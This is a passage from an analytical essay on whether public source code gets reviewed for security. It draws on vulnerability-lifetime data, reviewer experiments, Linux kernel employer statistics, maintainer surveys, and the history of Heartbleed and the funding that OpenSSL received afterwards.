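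An exponential curve fits the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days. On this curve, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code t days after their introduction is e^(−t/1501), which is about 61% after two years and 30% after five. The data are close to this, with 60% of the vulnerabilities lasting longer than 791 days.

On an exponential curve, a vulnerability that has lasted eight years has the same chance of disappearing in the next year as one introduced yesterday, about 22%. If readers quickly caught the easy flaws and left the hard ones for later, one would expect the older vulnerability to have a lower chance. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the results were consistent with people finding a project's vulnerabilities in random order, which is also one of the assumptions behind Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

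These percentages cover only flaws that someone eventually fixed. They leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the real share that survives two years could be higher. It could also be lower, because developers often fix flaws before the next release, or without establishing whether they affect security, and those flaws usually don't get a CVE. Google's tool syzkaller, which feeds the kernel many unusual inputs to make it fail, had led to more than 3,000 fixes, most of them without a CVE.

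Differences in code age weaken the comparison between projects. A project that began three years ago can't contain a seven-year-old vulnerability, even if nobody has checked it. Developers who rewrite a lot of code also remove old flaws by accident. Chromium is about a decade younger than OpenSSL, and the two had very different staffs, so their average vulnerability lifetimes don't show that Chromium's readers found flaws more than three times as fast. Code age also complicates the trend over time. The mean lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year rose by about 43 days a year, but the code was getting older too.

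Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore compared the age of vulnerabilities with the age of the code as a whole in four projects (Firefox, Chromium, the kernel and Apache). In all four, vulnerabilities were younger on average, and in Chromium the gap was growing. They took this as a sign that searching for vulnerabilities works, because without effective searching, vulnerable code would last about as long as any other code. They also saw a hint that the oldest parts of some projects were becoming safe.

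This is evidence in favor of open projects. Vulnerabilities would also be younger than the surrounding code if people mostly searched new code, but the researchers doubted this explanation because they did not believe that searchers treat old code very differently from even older code. A vulnerability's lifetime doesn't show whether a volunteer, an employee or an automated tool deserves credit for ending it.

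### What reviewers see when the flaw is in front of them

Code records don't show whether a flaw went unnoticed because nobody read the code or because the people who read it missed the flaw. Researchers can find out with an experiment, because they plant the flaw and know who has seen the code. In an early experiment, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) had people review web applications specifically for security. According to Braz and colleagues, the reviewers were not very effective at finding the vulnerabilities.

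Braz and colleagues ran a larger experiment online. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The researchers had hidden one vulnerability in it, along with an ordinary bug, and didn't mention security.

Both vulnerabilities in the experiment came from failing to check what a user enters, as did the one in the calendar library, which lacked a length check. For 80 participants, the vulnerability was an SQL injection. The program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter text that changed the command. Programmers learn about this flaw from textbooks and even cartoons. For the other 66 participants, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unintended advantage by entering a negative one.

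In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. Participants were thus about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues described it as seven times as likely to be found, but that figure is the ratio of the odds, not of the probabilities.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the unchecked number. Sixty participants, 41% of the total, missed the flaw both times. Of the 66 participants whose code contained the unchecked number, 45 never found it. Eight people said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

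Everyone who looked again had received the warning, so extra time could explain some of the 20 additional finds. It is probably not the main reason, since nobody found the ordinary bug on the second attempt. Several participants said they had been checking whether the code worked and hadn't thought about security until the warning. Experience in open-source development made no significant difference in the first review, but people did better if they often reviewed code or usually considered vulnerabilities when writing their own.

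A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (2022), tested the effect of instructions by randomly assigning 150 participants to four groups. One group received no security instructions, another was asked to focus on security, and the other two used security checklists, one of them tailored. Participants asked to focus on security were at least eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities as those given no security instructions. The checklists brought no further improvement.

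If the eightfold figure is also a ratio of odds, the gain in probability is less than eightfold but still large. A reviewer with a 20% chance of finding a vulnerability without instructions would have about a 67% chance with them. A project can get this benefit with little effort by asking its reviewers to look for vulnerabilities, but it can't instruct people who open a file for their own purposes, as most of the calendar library's readers did.

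The detection rate for the unchecked number is close to the 20% chance assumed earlier for someone who reads the calendar code. If reviewers succeed or fail independently, even mediocre ones can do well together. But the participants worked alone, so the experiments can't show whether real reviewers miss the same flaws or pay less attention when others are also looking.

The task was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The code was short, everything needed to spot the flaw was on the screen, and the later warning was always true. Someone who spends a weekend on the calendar library has thousands of lines to choose from and doesn't know whether any of them contains a vulnerability. But a maintainer knows the code far better than these participants could. The participants had also all agreed to review the code they were given, so their results can be used to estimate p but not q, the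 chance that anyone reads the code at all.

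## Who is paid: surveys and employment data

Code is more likely to be read if reading it is someone's job. For the Linux kernel, there are good records of who has such a job. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, contained 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers, and *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) sorts them by employer. Jonathan Corbet edits LWN, a news site that covers Linux, and works on the kernel.

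Known volunteers wrote 3.9% of the changes, consultants wrote 2.7%, and people whose employer Corbet could not determine wrote 9.8%. The remaining 83.6% came from people with a known employer, most often Intel (11.1%), Google (7.7%) or Red Hat (5.8%). If the consultants were paid, the paid share was about 86% if everyone in the unknown group was a volunteer and about 96% if none was.

### How the kernel became paid work

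More than 70% of the Linux kernel's code already came from paid developers when Corbet first counted in 2007, according to the Linux Foundation's *Jonathan Corbet on Linux Kernel Contributions, Community, and Core Needs*. This surprised even Corbet, because people still thought of Linux as the work of "kids who haven't moved out of their parents basements."

The Linux Foundation, an industry-funded nonprofit that supports the kernel's development, later published the counts in regular reports. The paid share was 75% in the report that covered kernels up to version 3.2 and more than 80% in the one that ran up to version 3.18. By 2017 it had passed 85%, according to the foundation's *Linux Kernel Developer* (2017). Known volunteers wrote 14.6% of the changes in the 2012 report and 7.7% in the 2016 report, according to ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016). Their share was 8.2% a year later and about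 6.4% in two releases that LWN analyzed in 2025.

The 3.9% for version 6.19 is the lowest of these figures, but a single release can be unusual. One developer's reorganization of the sound code accounted for 459 changes in 6.19, compared with 554 from all known volunteers. The LWN and Linux Foundation numbers also aren't independent of each other, because Corbet co-wrote the foundation's reports.

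The 2017 report attributed the long decline to a shortage of kernel developers. According to the Linux Foundation, people who show they can submit good changes have little trouble finding a job. This is the signaling incentive that Lerner and Tirole described, and it complicates the contrast between paid and unpaid work. Some of today's employees learned the kernel as volunteers, so companies benefit from training they didn't pay for. But the kernel also tends to lose its most capable volunteers to paid jobs, where their employers influence what they work on.

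Most newcomers don't stay long. Corbet followed 5,424 people who made their first contribution between early 2019 and mid-2022. Of these, 36% contributed to only one release, and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025. The figures don't separate employees from volunteers. Such turnover makes the number of contributors a poor guide to how many people know the code well enough to judge a report about it.

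### From an email address to an employer

LWN pointed out in its 2007 study that very few developers state who paid for a change. Corbet's software therefore starts with the author's email address. A company address usually identifies the employer. For a personal address, the software checks a list of known affiliations, which Corbet compiled partly by asking developers. Corbet (2009) explained in *Re: Who wrote 2.6.28*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, that some had answered on the condition that he not share the information.

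The list needs constant updating because people can change jobs and keep the same email address. The developer Theodore Tso gave the example of Alan Cox, who was about to move from Red Hat to Intel without changing his. Corbet replied that the software could handle such moves if someone kept the list current, which was "always a challenge."

When neither the address nor the list is enough to classify a change, it goes into the unknown group. *Who writes the Linux kernel?* (2007) quotes LWN's definitions, which separate this group from "none", the label for developers known to work on their own time. An unknown developer could be a student, the owner of a tiny company or an engineer at a large one who used a personal address. One reader commenting on the 6.19 figures was proud to have contributed a second change under "employer: unknown". Another replied that someone would eventually email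 to ask how to count it.

Counting the whole unknown group as volunteers raises the volunteer share from 3.9% to 13.7%, still a small minority. The software also credits unpaid weekend work to the employer if it comes from a work email address, so the volunteer share could be somewhat higher than 13.7%, but nobody knows by how much.

Employees accept an even larger share of changes than they write. A maintainer who accepts someone else's change adds a line called a sign-off. In Linux 6.19, known volunteers added 1.6% of these lines and people with unknown employers added 3.1%. Together, these two groups wrote nearly 14% of the changes but accepted less than 5%. Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes but signed off on 11.8%, more than any other company's employees, because Meta employs several maintainers who handle other people's work.

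Five people added about a quarter of the sign-offs, a small core like the one Raymond described. The busiest, Jakub Kicinski, signed off 991 changes in a 70-day release cycle, or about 14 a day. Security fixes generally need a maintainer's sign-off too, so nearly everyone who decides whether to accept a kernel fix has an employer. They therefore probably make most of these decisions during working hours.

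### Small libraries

The calendar library, with two unpaid maintainers, is much more typical of the projects in surveys by Tidelift, a company whose business was paying maintainers on behalf of corporate customers. In its *Open source maintenance can be stressful, lonely, and financially unrewarding*, 44% of maintainers said they worked alone, and 20% said they had one co-maintainer.

Tidelift surveyed more than 300 maintainers in late 2022 and classified 60% as unpaid hobbyists, 23% as semi-professionals who earned some of their income from maintaining projects, and 13% as professionals who earned most or all of it that way (Tidelift, 2023). Its next survey, in mid-2024, drew more than 400 responses and gave almost the same result, as the title of *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* indicates. Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that about 12% could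 live on the work.

In Tidelift's first survey, 46% of maintainers said they received no pay, compared with 60% in the 2022 survey. The difference probably comes from the wording. Tidelift's *Despite increasing demands, most maintainers still don't get paid for their work* explained that a fifth of those who called themselves unpaid in 2022 did receive some income, presumably so little that "semi-professional" seemed an exaggeration. Without them, the unpaid share falls to about 48%, close to the first survey's figure.

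A few hundred people who chose to answer are not a random sample of maintainers. Tidelift argued publicly that more maintainers should get paid, so its surveys may have appealed most to people unhappy about working for free, which would make the unpaid share too high. Maintainers who had no time to spare or had already abandoned their projects were less likely to answer, which could easily make it too low.

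Maintainers who are paid more tend to work longer hours. In Tidelift's *The more maintainers get paid, the more they work on open source*, 81% of the professionals spent more than 20 hours a week on maintenance, compared with 27% of the semi-professionals. Pay may allow maintainers to work more hours, or those who already work long hours may be better at finding funding. Either way, unpaid maintainers do a smaller share of the work than their share of the maintainer population. If unpaid hobbyists averaged five hours a week, semi-professionals 15 and professionals 30, the 60 hobbyists in every 100 respondents would contribute 300 of the 1,035 weekly hours, or 29%.

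Grams's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that almost 60% of Tidelift's respondents had quit or considered quitting a project. The figure combines those who quit with those who only considered it, which is much less serious. But the calendar library would lose half the people who can do triage if one of its maintainers left.

Money would help only some maintainers. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* noted that maintainers in both Tidelift's survey and the foundation's own survey of contributors ranked motives such as learning, creative work and making an impact above pay. When Tidelift asked what respondents disliked about the role, 37% chose users who were too demanding. A grant doesn't make users less demanding, and they may well expect more from a maintainer who has one.

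*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the main worry about AI-assisted work was burnout, and maintainers estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were AI-generated or of low quality. On smaller projects, the main worry was code quality. A survey about AI contributions probably attracts people who have had trouble with them, and 234 responses leave few for each size of project. Still, if large projects have more paid staff, as the kernel does, then a salary does little to protect maintainers from a growing queue of changes.

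Funding is also very uneven across open source. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) takes this comparison from six authors writing for a computing society, who added that most users of open source never pay. The two foundations do different things, so the ratio of more than 100 to 1 doesn't measure how well each supports its programmers. Neither foundation's money would normally reach the maintainers of a calendar library that belongs to no foundation.

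### How much time goes to security

The best evidence on how people divide their time comes from the 2020 Free and Open-Source Software (FOSS) Contributor Survey, which the Linux Foundation ran with Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science. The survey received 1,866 responses (AIwire, *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues*, 2020), and the published results cover 1,196 contributors (Linux Foundation, *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2020).

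About 75% of the respondents had full-time jobs, and 52% had an employer who paid them specifically to develop open-source software. BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time* reported that respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security and had little desire to spend more. At that rate, someone who contributes ten hours a week would spend about 12 hours a year on security. If triaging the calendar flaw takes two three-hour evenings, triage alone would take half of that time.

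Volunteers alone can't explain the low average, because more than half of the respondents were paid. If the volunteers spent no time on security, the paid respondents averaged 2.27 ÷ 0.5165, or 4.4%, and if the volunteers spent any, the paid average was lower. An employer who pays for open-source work therefore gets at most about two hours of security work in a 44-hour week, if these respondents are typical.

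The survey's respondents may not be representative of open-source contributors. The Linux Foundation (2020) openly invited contributors to take part and presented the survey as a way to improve security, which gave people who care about security a reason to respond. If they were overrepresented, the true share of time spent on security would be even lower than 2.27%. On the other hand, respondents estimated their own time, and many would not have counted an hour spent writing a careful length check as security work. The figure therefore best describes time spent on security as a separate task, which is the kind of work that triage and audits require.

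The unwillingness to spend more time is harder to dismiss. It fits respondents' main motives, which were adding a feature or fix they needed, learning, and doing creative or enjoyable work. Triage offers little of any of these. TechRadar's *Corporate involvement in open-source projects might not always be a good thing* reported the survey's suggestion that companies require training in secure development for the people they pay. Projects can only ask their volunteers to take such training.

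Small projects often have no specific person to ask about security. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) describes earlier interviews with 27 maintainers, only five of whom knew of a security role in their project. The 2024 study itself covered maintainers of projects that already had a published vulnerability. The researchers started with 1,920 projects in a GitHub database, approached only maintainers who had made their contact details public, and got 80 survey responses and 22 interviews.

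Some maintainers in this group ignored vulnerability reports altogether, even though they had more reason than most to prepare for the next one. Others let people report vulnerabilities in public before a fix existed. The maintainers most wanted help with analysis and triage, help setting up security features, and money reserved for security work. The last request suggests that they don't expect general funding to go toward security by default.

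### Paid commits and paid security work

Companies pay for changes they need. In October 2026, version 7.3 of the Linux kernel set records with 18,765 commits (recorded changes) from 3,021 developers. About a third of the first test version's patch, by size, was code for a new generation of AMD graphics chips, including a huge set of hardware definitions, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. AMD has an obvious reason to pay for that code, since its new chips need it to work with Linux, but much less reason to pay someone to reread eight-year-old code that parses calendar invitations.

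The Linux Foundation quotes a Toyota manager describing company contributions as "strategic initiatives with measurable returns on investment." Those returns are fairly easy to measure for a graphics driver but hard to see for a security audit, whose benefits go partly to competitors.

Large projects also dominate commit counts, however many people depend on the small ones. Suppose one large project accepts 10,000 commits a year and companies pay for 90% of them, while nine small libraries accept 100 commits each and companies pay for 10%. The large project's paid staff handle 100 vulnerability reports a year. Each library receives ten, which its maintainers handle in their free time.

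| | Large project | Nine libraries together | All ten projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10,000 | 900 | 10,900 |
| Paid commits | 9,000 (90%) | 90 (10%) | 9,090 (83%) |
| Vulnerability reports | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Reports that volunteers handle | 0 | 90 (100%) | 90 (47%) |

Companies pay for 83% of all commits, but volunteers handle nearly half of the reports. If every project counts equally, the average paid share of commits is 18%. Equal weights make sense for a bank whose payment program includes all ten projects, because a serious flaw in any one of them may be enough for an attacker. That bank depends on volunteers for nine of the ten.

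The paid share is a poor measure of who does security work, even within the large project. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 commits fix vulnerabilities. Paid developers wrote 90% of all commits, but the 1,000 that volunteers wrote could include all 100 fixes or none of them.

Volunteers probably do not write most of the real kernel's security fixes. Google runs the kernel on its own servers and Red Hat sells a version of it, so both lose money if it is insecure. Both were also prominent among the employers of people who reported kernel vulnerabilities. Companies with that much at stake can justify paying for security work even though others benefit too, as in Varian's total-effort case. The calendar library has many users with a little at stake, but probably none with enough to justify hiring someone.

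### What "volunteer-built" describes

The calendar library is volunteer-built, and so are about half of similar projects, if Tidelift's respondents are at all typical. The early kernel that Raymond wrote about was volunteer-built too, but today's kernel isn't, even if everyone in the unknown group is counted as a volunteer. Calling open source as a whole volunteer-built confuses the number of projects with the amount of code.

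Even where volunteers did write the software, that doesn't show whether anyone checks it. Linux is weak evidence that volunteers will keep public code secure, because most of the people who write and accept its changes are paid by an employer. Small libraries are a better test because the work there is usually done by volunteers, if anyone does it.

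## Heartbleed, and what funding changed at OpenSSL

OpenSSL has better records than most small libraries of what happens when companies start paying for work that volunteers used to do. Other programs use it to encrypt data they send over the internet, and by 2014 a large share of web servers depended on it. A handful of people maintained it, most in their spare time. On April 7, 2014, the project announced Heartbleed, a vulnerability that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. Companies that had used OpenSSL for years without paying then began to fund it.

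### A request with a false length

Heartbleed was a vulnerability in OpenSSL's code for heartbeat, a feature of TLS, the standard that websites use to encrypt their traffic. Heartbeat lets either computer check that a TLS connection still works. One computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL's code used the stated length without checking it against the actual length of the text it received.

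An attacker could therefore send the five letters "hello" and claim the message was 60,000 characters long. The server would return "hello" and the next 59,995 characters in its memory, which might include other users' passwords or the secret key the site used to prove its identity. The attacker couldn't choose which part of the memory came back, but could repeat the request as often as necessary.

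Heartbleed was similar to the flaw in the calendar library. In both cases nobody had added a length check, but the calendar code writes too many characters into a space, while OpenSSL read too many out of one. Understanding the mistake took no special knowledge of encryption. Heartbleed "doesn't require any interesting crypto," according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2014). But ordinary use would never have exposed it, because legitimate software always states the true length, and a server that leaked its memory kept running normally.

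Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany who had co-written the heartbeat standard, wrote the code in 2011. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed it, missed the flaw and added the code to the project on December 31, 2011. It reached users in version 1.0.1 on March 14, 2012. According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, Seggelmann was an unpaid volunteer. The same article states that Neel Mehta of Google's security team discovered the mistake around March 21, 2014, and reported it on April 1. Two days later, researchers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently. OpenSSL released the fix on the day the flaw was made public.

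Both finders worked for companies. Mehta found the flaw in a "laborious" review of the source code, according to Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014), and Codenomicon's researchers came across it while improving a testing product. Reading the code did reveal the flaw once someone with the skill had paid time to do it.

Heartbleed stayed in the code for 828 days. That was less than a third of the average lifetime of an OpenSSL vulnerability, which is about seven years, though many people thought it was scandalously long.

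Installing the fix took much longer than writing it. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites estimates that 24% to 55% of popular websites using TLS were exposed, and that the 100 most visited sites installed the fix within 48 hours. Smaller sites were slower, and more than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable in late June 2014. A search in July 2019 found about 91,000 vulnerable devices. Meanwhile, attackers stole the social insurance numbers of about 900 Canadian taxpayers and the records of 4.5 million American hospital patients.

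### OpenSSL in early 2014

Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation and handled OpenSSL's finances, described those finances a few days after the Heartbleed announcement in an essay, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News reprinted. The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. In the week after Heartbleed, it received roughly 200 more donations, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000. That would buy 36 hours of a developer's time at the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour.

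Besides taking donations, the foundation sold support contracts and consulting, although its revenue had never reached $1 million in a year. Customers paid for new features, for versions that ran on their own equipment, or for help with FIPS 140-2, an American government standard for encryption software. Almost none paid for code review or for preparing releases. Marquess's essay contradicts a later claim by OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open standards, that OpenSSL's resources came exclusively from small donations.

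Some of this money may have made security worse. The US Department of Defense had supported the FIPS work for over a decade, and Marquess thought this work arguably harmed the code while taking scarce people away from improving it. OpenSSL was short of people as well as money. The foundation had signed contracts worth about $100,000, or 400 hours at its usual rate, that nobody was free to work on. The few people who knew the code well enough put their day jobs, their families and OpenSSL itself first.

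Accounts differ on how many people that was. Walden counted no full-time developers, while Marquess counted one, Henson. Henson had no other employer and lived on contract work, so the disagreement is about whether someone can work full-time on a project without a salary for it. Under the definition used so far, Henson was a paid worker while building a feature for a customer and a volunteer while reviewing code that no customer had ordered. Marquess told LinuxInsider that the rest were "mostly part-time volunteers with full-time day jobs." OpenForum Europe put the whole team at 11 people, ten of them volunteers. In *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, Ericson counted fewer than ten regular contributors and "1 1/2 maintainers."

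Their backlog of unresolved bug reports and requests had grown steadily to almost 1,500, some of them years old. The project had no policy for handling vulnerabilities and still supported a version from 2005. Walden also described the code as hard to understand, which discouraged new contributors.

### Did the law fail, or its condition?

Heartbleed seems to refute Linus's law. The code was public and very widely used, and the flaw was simple, yet nobody reported it for two years. Marquess listed those who could have noticed it, starting with Seggelmann, who was an expert on the feature, and the OpenSSL team, which had reviewed the change. He also included the multinational companies and government agencies that used the library and had large resources, and the academic researchers who had studied OpenSSL's code in detail for years and whose careers would have benefited from finding the flaw.

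Raymond replied in an interview that in Heartbleed's case "there weren't any eyeballs." Seggelmann agreed that too few people were scrutinizing OpenSSL, according to The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014). On this view, Heartbleed is not evidence against Linus's law, because the law applies only when enough people examine the code, and too few did.

That defense can easily make the law impossible to disprove. This happens if the only evidence that enough people looked is that someone found the flaw, because any flaw that lasts then shows that too few people looked. Testing the law requires measuring how much attention the code received separately from whether anyone found the flaw.

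The two-year delay is weak evidence by itself of how many people had read the heartbeat code. If each reader had a 20% chance of noticing the flaw, a single reader would have missed it 80% of the time and ten independent readers would all have missed it 11% of the time, so the delay would favor the view that few people had read the code. If each reader had only a 2% chance, those figures would be 98% and 82%, and the delay would hardly help distinguish few readers from many. The flaw was simple, but the surrounding code was not, and Henson had reviewed the change partly to see whether the feature worked.

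The timing of the discoveries is more informative. Nobody reported the flaw for two years, and then two teams found it within about two weeks of each other. If searchers had been finding it at a constant rate of once every two years, the chance of a second discovery that soon after the first would have been about 2%. More people were probably looking at encryption code by then, since serious flaws in Apple's encryption code and in GnuTLS, an alternative to OpenSSL, had become public in February and March 2014. The 2% figure deserves only modest weight because it was calculated for a coincidence that people had already noticed.

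The best test came after the announcement, when attention to OpenSSL rose sharply for reasons unrelated to how many flaws remained in it. If few people had looked before, the newcomers should have found many old flaws, and they did. Walden found that only five of the 91 vulnerabilities reported between 2014 and 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed.

So the "too few eyeballs" defense is testable, and it holds up fairly well. But it supports only the claim that flaws come to light when enough capable people look for them, which hardly anyone disputes. Supporters of open source had also suggested that public code would attract those people. OpenSSL had been public for 15 years and was among the most widely used libraries in the world. If it didn't attract enough readers, then being open and popular is not enough to ensure review, and a company can't assume that someone has checked a library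 just because many people use it.

But the company could have checked whether the condition held. Anyone who looked could see the growing backlog and the tiny team without knowing which flaws the code contained. Marquess wrote that the mystery was that such things hadn't happened more often, not that "a few overworked volunteers missed this bug."

### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

Marquess asked for at least half a dozen full-time team members and thought the companies that used OpenSSL should pay for them. On April 24, 2014, 17 days after the announcement, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), the kind of consortium that Lerner and Tirole had thought such funding would need.

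Thirteen companies joined at the start, including Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. By August 2015, OpenForum Europe counted 19 members. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's director, had recruited the first group by phone in a single night, mostly from his personal contacts. This was a simple answer to the free-rider problem. Each company could see that its rivals were paying the same amount, and $100,000 a year was less than many of them would have paid one engineer.

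A steering committee with representatives of the member companies decided which projects got money, and a board of developers advised it. The money could pay for full-time developers, security audits, testing equipment or travel to meetings. Zemlin told IT World Canada that the money came without conditions and that the help had to respect each project's own norms. The lack of conditions mattered for review and triage, which earlier customers hadn't wanted to buy.

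The initiative granted $1.61 million to 11 projects. OpenSSL received $550,000 of that, about a third. The next largest grant was $250,000 for Reproducible Builds, which lets users check that a finished program was built from its published source code. Two projects that keep computers' clocks accurate received $330,000 between them, and the encryption program GnuPG received $60,000. The initiative spent another $95,000 on an audit of OpenSSL, and $240,000 on training and on research into popular projects.

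The CII paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years. If the $550,000 covered only their pay, it came to about $92,000 per developer per year. Nokia's network division also responded to Heartbleed, with the largest single contribution in OpenSSL's history, spread over two years. Nokia said this multiplied the funding OpenSSL had received so far by five, according to SDxCentral (2014). Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, OpenSSL had grown from two main developers to 15 team members, four of them full-time and paid.

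### Before and after

Walden, a computer scientist, measured what followed with a method called regression discontinuity design. It fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, and then checks whether the lines meet. In Walden's equation, the value in month t is

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

where c is the month of the event, D is 0 before it and 1 from then on, and ε is the part that the lines don't explain. The level just before the event is α, and β₁ is the trend. The sudden jump is τ, while β₂ is the change in the trend. If the project had simply continued on its old course, τ and β₂ would both be close to zero.

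Walden measured activity over the 50 months on either side of April 2014. Commits jumped by an estimated 122 a month from a level of 46 before Heartbleed, more than tripling. The monthly numbers vary a lot, and the 95% confidence interval for the jump runs from about 60 to 185 commits. The number of people contributing in a typical month rose from about seven to about 21.

OpenSSL had 51 contributors before Heartbleed and 554 afterwards, though 331 of the 554 made only one commit. Publicity drew what looked like the crowd Raymond had promised, but far fewer people stayed, as with newcomers to the Linux kernel.

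The code also improved. Walden measured this change using a cutoff of February 2015, when the team reformatted all the code and began a large cleanup. The code shrank by about 11%, partly because developers deleted support for outdated machines and an old, insecure encryption protocol. Deleting code also removes any undiscovered flaws in it. The deepest nesting of instructions inside other instructions fell from 13 levels to seven, which makes the code easier to review. Walden first chose the cutoff by looking at graphs of the data, which overstates the statistical certainty of the jumps, but the project's announcements of the cleanup confirm the date.

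From July 2014, a member of the core team had to approve every change, and from 2017 two people had to. The number of automated tests rose from 42 in the version that contained Heartbleed to 152 in 2019. An overworked team with 1,500 open issues would probably not have found time for these reviews and tests without paid staff.

Vulnerability reports also rose. OpenSSL's list shows 66 from before Heartbleed and 110 from the five and a half years after it. Walden compared the earlier figure with about 16 years of the project's history, but the list only begins in 2002, so that figure covers about 12 years of reporting. Walden made a simple comparison of these counts and did not apply the regression method to them.

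| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Average per year | Average severity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Finding and fixing flaws makes a project safer but can also lengthen its list of CVEs, so choosing the library with fewer CVEs can mean choosing the less safe one. Suppose two libraries each contain 100 hidden flaws and nobody adds any more. Researchers find and fix four a year in the first and 30 a year in the second. After three years, the first library has 12 CVEs and 88 hidden flaws, while the second has 90 CVEs and ten hidden flaws.

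This inference holds only if the reports are of old flaws, because a rise could also mean that developers were adding new ones faster. Only five of the 91 were in new code, which Walden took as proof of a substantial improvement. It is good evidence that people removed many old flaws, but weaker evidence that the new code was clean. If OpenSSL's flaws last about seven years on average and disappear at a constant rate, then by the end of 2016 people would have found only about 19% of those introduced in mid-2015. Closer scrutiny should have raised that share, but nobody knows by how much.

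After 2016, reports fell back to about seven a year, the same rate as in the four years before Heartbleed, and they were less severe on average. Perhaps the dangerous flaws that were easy to find were gone, or outside researchers had moved on. A count of reports can't distinguish between these explanations, and Walden concluded that it is not a useful measure of a project's security.

### Money or attention

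Walden's study covers only OpenSSL, so it has no comparison group. It can show that the project changed abruptly after Heartbleed, but Heartbleed brought money and attention at the same time, so the size of the change doesn't show how much of it the money caused. Walden suggested comparing OpenSSL with GnuTLS and with BoringSSL, Google's own version of OpenSSL. GnuTLS could be especially useful if it received much of the extra attention but little of the money. If reports of old flaws rose at GnuTLS too, attention would probably be the main cause of the rise. If GnuTLS's review rules and backlog didn't improve, that would be some evidence that money led to the improvements at OpenSSL.

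The details of the OpenSSL case suggest that attention led to the discovery of most of the flaws. The auditors the CII hired reported several possible problems, but only one entry in OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits them. Sixteen entries name the technique that exposed the flaw, and in all 16 it was fuzz testing, the use of malformed inputs to make a program fail. Nine of those came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google runs for open-source projects. That service also costs money, but Google pays for it, not the project.

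The grants had a clearer effect on what happens after someone finds a flaw. The CII paid for the team's first in-person meeting, in late 2014, where members drafted OpenSSL's security policy, release plan and style guide. Funded developers then had working hours to apply them. This pattern fits the prediction from Varian's model that a larger crowd helps mostly with finding flaws.

### Who pays for OpenSSL now

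OpenSSL (2023) described the CII's grants as a short-term measure and wrote that sponsorship varied too much from year to year to support hiring. Since 2020, support contracts have been the project's main source of income. In August 2023 it had just over 70, which paid for eight full-time consultants in engineering, management and administration. That was roughly the staff Marquess had asked for in the essay nine years earlier.

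Companies bought these contracts for help with old versions that the project no longer updated for everyone else, or for the right to use OpenSSL's FIPS certificate under their own brand. A company can't get either by waiting for someone else to pay, as it can with a fix in the public code, so free-riding doesn't stop OpenSSL from selling them. Neither is a security review, but the income supports developers whose work benefits every user. OpenSSL had also sold contracts in 2014, but most of those paid for a specific piece of work and left nothing over for maintenance.

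OpenSSL has since divided its work between a company, the OpenSSL Corporation, and a nonprofit, the OpenSSL Foundation. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reported that in 2025 it grew to 21 staff, earned all of its revenue from support contracts and roughly broke even. Not all of the staff write code, as the OpenSSL Conference website lists legal, support and operations staff among the team of about twenty.

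The foundation relies on gifts. In the year to July 2024, sponsors including Bloomberg, Microsoft and Mercedes-Benz helped it hire more staff, and the grant program Alpha-Omega paid for another security audit (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). Its largest supporters each commit at least $100,000 (OpenSSL Foundation, *Our Supporters*). *OpenSSL Foundation Code Protectors Program*, a post by the hosting company is\*hosting, which also gives money, names Cisco, the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency and the OpenSSL Corporation among them. Some of the foundation's gifts therefore come from the corporation's support contracts.

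The project also publishes who writes and reviews its code. The figures for 2026 cover only part of the year.

| Group | Commits, 2025 | Reviews, 2025 | Commits, 2026 | Reviews, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL's own organizations | 49.9% | 71.8% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| Other companies | 29.5% | 26.0% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Individuals | 20.6% | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.1% |

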